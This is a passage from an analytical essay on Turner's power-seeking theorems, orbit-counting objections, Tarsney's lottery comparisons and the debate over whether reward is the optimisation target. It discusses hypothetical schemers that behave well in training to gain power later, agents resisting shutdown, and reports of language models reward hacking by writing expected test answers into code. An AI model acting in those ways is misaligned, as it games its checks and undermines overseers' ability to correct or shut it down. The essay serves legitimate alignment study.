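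The proof also requires that the agent could not have walked into the new situation from a training state, a condition the paper doesn't list. Suppose that in training an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 stayed in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 9. A door it never opened leads to a place where it can either shut down for a single reward of 5 or stay in another room for no reward. Going through the door is worth about 4, so staying was optimal. After the exchange, the room behind the door gives a reward of 5 per step, and going through the door is worth about 40. The new goal would have sent the agent through the door in training, so it no longer fits the training data. CoinRun avoids this problem because the player cannot walk from one level into another.

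The uniform draw brings back the counting assumption. Training restricts the rewards of the states the agent visited, and the draw treats the unvisited states as interchangeable. The same 90% bound would apply in the unfamiliar building even to an agent that had accepted shutdown a million times in training, because the model gives the new shutdown state its own unrelated reward. The model therefore leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones.

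*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks this kind of reasoning in a related debate, over whether training will produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. It offers a parody with the same structure, which concludes that neural networks should always memorise their training data and fail on anything new. If a network must sort 100 new photographs into two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, all equally consistent with its training data, and only one is entirely correct. But trained networks often label most new photographs correctly, which would be very unlikely if training picked a labelling at random.

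CoinRun is evidence against a uniform draw. A goal with random rewards for unseen states would have sent the agent to some arbitrary place. Instead, the agent ran competently to the end of the level, following a simple rule that had worked before. This failure shows that agents can learn goals their developers did not intend, but predicting which unintended goal an agent will learn requires knowing which rules training favours.

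The forum commenter thought it more reasonable to assume a random choice for new situations than for the whole reward function, but still not very realistic. The commenter also doubted that the proof would carry over if a neural network of fixed size represented the reward. Elstner replied that it should be enough to exchange the rewards of images the network had not seen in training, and the commenter accepted that a similar theorem might hold. Such a theorem would have to show that this exchange is possible. The network uses the same weights to compute rewards for seen and unseen images, so there may be no setting of the weights that exchanges two rewards and keeps all the others the same. Krakovna and Kramar list the random selection of a goal among their simplifying assumptions, and call for work on how likely these are to hold.

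### When more power suits any goal

Some claims about power do apply to a single agent with a known goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney doesn't use permutations, but compares positions by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that each makes available. If one position offers everything that another does and more, no agent that maximises expected utility can do worse by choosing it. This holds even for an agent that values shutdown most, provided it can still shut down later. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, as all-purpose resources might, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers it.

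Such clear comparisons are rare, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. With three outcomes, for example, the first lets the agent eliminate an outcome and get an even chance of the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

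| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility if it eliminates the worst | Expected utility if it boosts the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to eliminate the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please prefers to boost the best. Permuting the utilities within either row doesn't change the agent's choice, so all members of an orbit choose the same way. Even an exchangeable prior therefore doesn't settle which choice is more likely unless we know how much weight each orbit deserves.

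Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could satisfy any goal, so most agents would find such power tempting unless gaining it required large sacrifices or their prospects were already good. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to that, the claim may be of little help in predicting what AI agents will do. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI agents' goals will be random or close to it.

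### Tests on trained models

Experiments on trained agents measure something different from an orbit count. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* tests a type of reward function designed to make agents useful but neutral about how long they keep running. The results are initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents. They are consistent with Turner's theorems, which allow for rewards that lead an agent to accept shutdown.

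A high rate of resistance would not confirm the theorems either. If a model disabled its off switch in nine trials out of ten, that would be a serious finding about the model, but every trial would test one model from one training process. The theorems are about counts of reward functions, most of which nobody has used to train an agent. A closer test would be to train many agents by the same method, permute the rewards between runs, and compare the share of agents that avoid shutdown with the predicted bound. Even then, the result would show how the training method responds to permuted rewards, but developers could choose rewards that are nothing like a random member of an orbit.

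## Turner's later reservations

Turner has criticised his own papers on two grounds. He objects that the 2021 paper treats reward as the agent's goal, which he now regards as a misunderstanding of how training works. He has written at length about reward. In one footnote, he has also dismissed both papers as irrelevant counting arguments, a criticism close to the orbit-counting objection.

Before he had either complaint, Turner disliked the idea of building maximisers. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. At that point, he used the power-seeking theorems as evidence for this view.

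After finishing his PhD in 2022, Turner published a retrospective on his website, TurnTrout. He was proud of the work but began with his mistakes. One reader asked why he wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. Turner answered that the research was better than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone later crediting it with solving alignment. The reader replied that they could imagine it, and that they had often shown the 2021 paper to reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind, who took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay. This is evidence that the paper was persuasive, but it may have persuaded the researchers through the view of reward that Turner soon rejected.

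### What reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argued that an agent trained with reward need not value reward. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights to make some actions more likely and others less. In simplified form, each update is

new w = w + α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here w is the network's weights, α is a step size, r is the reward and b is a baseline for comparison. The last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes the network more likely to repeat action a in state s. Reward sets how far the weights move in that direction.

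Suppose a network has a single weight w and shuts down with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The weight starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The step size is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network shuts down and receives a reward of 3, w rises to 1.5 and the probability of shutting down rises to 82%. If the reward is 1 instead, w rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The reward makes the network more likely to shut down, but the network doesn't contain a table that assigns shutdown a value of 3.

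In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button when an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever led the AI to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may therefore come to care about tidying without wanting to seize the button.

Trained policies can differ from optimal ones because training uses only the rewards the agent encounters. Suppose a robot never enters two rooms in a building during training. Swapping those rooms' rewards changes none of the training updates, so the same random choices produce an identical network. But the swap can change the optimal policy, which depends on every reward the robot could collect. Two reward functions in the same orbit can therefore have different optimal policies but produce the same trained agent.

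Turner acknowledged exceptions. Value iteration, which computes the value of every state, leads to an optimal policy under the right conditions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot be run in practice, maximises reward by definition. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment.

Critics thought the exceptions mattered more than he allowed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge positions it cannot search to the end. Turner replied that such a system might still pursue something that had accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. He would call reward its target only if most of its strength came from searching for reward directly. His critic answered that a deeper search corrects the network's errors and converges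 on the true reward. In Go, such programs give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning, not the margin. Treating reward as the goal of a strong search program is therefore a reasonable approximation.

Another commenter argued that even ordinary training will favour agents that aim at reward, because a sophisticated agent scores better by doing whatever earns reward than by completing the task as intended. Turner's essay contains a partial answer. Evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness, and selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. Reward-seeking therefore isn't guaranteed, but it could still be likely.

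### "Practically irrelevant to alignment"

In February 2023, when he presented the 2022 paper on TurnTrout, Turner still thought the theorems were "really cool". He wrote that the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the 2022 paper made it less strongly, since it also covers utility functions and learned policies. He also wrote that the 2022 paper, unlike the first, "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". He thought its results were informative about agents that choose based on outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

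On 16 May 2023 Turner added notes to two of his 2021 forum posts about the theorems. He called each post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions are not goals, real policies are not optimal, and reward usually serves to update the network. He expected the posts to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed his essay on reward. He again described the 2022 paper as more realistic and did not mention orbit counting.

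One of those posts depends less on reward than the note suggests, because in it Turner extends the theorems to any agent that assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. If a trained agent does this, the theorems apply to its utility function, whether or not that function resembles the training reward. The complaint about reward removes the assumption that developers can infer the agent's utility function from the reward they wrote. It affects the 2022 paper even less, because reward can serve there as an input to training without any assumption that the agent ever values it.

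### The 992 sums

Turner discussed counting arguments in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo he published on TurnTrout in March 2024. He mainly argued against the claim that ordinary training will produce schemers. A draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* inspired the memo, and the two share an example about addition.

There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Caballero and colleagues trained a neural network on 992 of these addition problems. A function that fits all 992 can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Such a function, picked at random, would on average get about one new problem in 20,000 right.

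The chance that it gets at least half of the new problems right is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 184 million. If there are N new problems, there are fewer than 2ᴺ ways to choose half of them, and the chance of getting any particular half right is (1/19,999) to the power of N/2. Multiplying the two gives the bound. Yet trained networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen, so training can't be picking at random from the functions that fit the training data.

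Networks can represent the bad functions, so incapacity is not the explanation either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data, and found many such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces. In one comparison, the bad networks classified less than 53% of new examples correctly, against 98.5% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

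Turner concluded that counting the functions that have some property doesn't show that training will probably produce one of them. In a footnote to that conclusion, he wrote, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," and named the 2021 and 2022 papers as his two contributions.

The parallel is a strong objection to Krakovna and Kramar's result, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits its data. It is a weaker objection to the argument from orbits of reward functions, because developers choose a reward function before training begins, and experiments on how networks generalise, such as the addition example, are little evidence of how developers choose. The reason to doubt equal weights on reward functions is that developers have purposes.

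The parallel does not refute the 2022 theorem either. The theorem can apply to a training procedure that strongly favours some networks over others, as long as permuting the procedure's parameter redirects the result. A procedure that always found the simplest rewarded behaviour could satisfy this condition. The addition example casts doubt on a later inference, from what happens under most parameter settings to what will happen under the setting that developers use.

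A counting argument can also fail in one area without failing in another. A defender of the scheming argument imagined guessing where a man called Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess if we don't know his tastes. The city also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, but learning that Bob recently played golf should hardly change our guess about where he ate. This reply is reasonable but limited, because we know much more about how developers choose rewards than about Bob's taste in food. Turner wrote that he had removed a common argument for scheming, not proved scheming impossible.

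Turner's footnote is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the 2022 paper a year earlier. He never explicitly withdrew the earlier judgement. When he annotated the same post in September 2024, he said he felt less pessimistic about alignment but left the sentence about realistic agents in place.

In reflections on TurnTrout dated October 2024, Turner said he felt "happy and proud" about the 281 theorems in his thesis. He also admitted that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, in case it misled people into using optimal policies to forecast what reinforcement learning produces. He again faulted the treatment of reward as a goal, and in the 2024 memo he blames the idea of reward-maximising agents for thousands of hours he spent on the theorems. He hasn't said so, but he may think that the 2022 paper identifies a real mechanism and that its counts cannot predict how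 often the mechanism leads to power-seeking. That view would remove most of the tension.

### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, whose arguments about deceptive AI Turner was criticising, agreed that counting functions doesn't work. He replied that his own arguments had always counted either programs or parameterisations, meaning settings of a network's weights. Many settings can implement the same function, so a single function may account for a large share of the settings.

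Suppose a 20-bit program draws a straight line through some data and a 90-bit program memorises the points. If we count all 100-bit programs and ignore any unused bits at the end, the first has 2⁸⁰ versions and the second has 2¹⁰. Counting programs therefore reflects how easy each function is to implement, whereas counting functions would give the two equal weight. There may be many memorising programs, so these two figures don't settle which kind is more common overall.

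Turner accepted that counting weight settings was "far more appropriate" than counting functions, citing evidence that the share of weight settings that implement a function is a good guide to how often training produces it. But Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make the argument effectively. Turner thought counts of programs were even less relevant, because they have nothing to do with neural networks.

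To apply the orbit theorems to an agent's weights, one would have to show that the weight settings that lead it to avoid shutdown take up at least as much space as those that lead it to accept shutdown. Exchanging two rewards doesn't show this, because it changes the reward function, not the weights.

### Training for agency

Turner's memo covered models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback. It excluded training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous. A commenter asked about rewarding powerful systems for results on a wide range of tasks, for an extremely long time, until they learn to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that such training might be a serious mistake. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, adding that its scope could be broad. He considered this method more dangerous than training a model to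 predict text, but he didn't think disaster would follow by default.

By 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models as agents for long tasks. The case the memo excluded had become central, so the memo offers little reassurance about these systems. But Turner's concession doesn't answer the objection to the orbit count. Although an agent that pursues outcomes is closer to the agents in the theorems, and keeping its options open may well help it, how likely it is to resist shutdown still depends on which outcomes it learned to pursue. Krakovna made a similar concession in reply to feedback on her work with Kramar, agreeing that they had made a strong assumption in supposing that an agent learns a goal from the compatible set. She hadn't intended the result to cover language models, though she thought some version might hold for fine-tuned ones.

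Turner revisited reward in December 2025 in a post on TurnTrout. By then, language models were known for "reward hacking", such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. Turner replied that these models exploit badly specified tasks, which is different from wanting the reward signal itself. In an earlier comment, posted under his username TurnTrout, he had described one such model as optimising for passing the tests. He also noted that Anthropic's model Claude almost never modified its own reward function in a company experiment that tried to lead it to do so.

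Turner still held that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, but he now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He had argued then that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was. Language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner dropped his earlier argument but still predicted that standard training would not spontaneously produce an agent that prefers reward to completing its task.

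A commenter on the forum version of Turner's post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, thought this distinction might not be very reassuring. OpenAI's o3 model seemed to want to "solve the task", and sometimes did so in strange ways that training had never specifically rewarded. If that tendency grew, the commenter argued, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward. This worry is based on how particular models behave, not on the power-seeking theorems, which Turner's post doesn't discuss.
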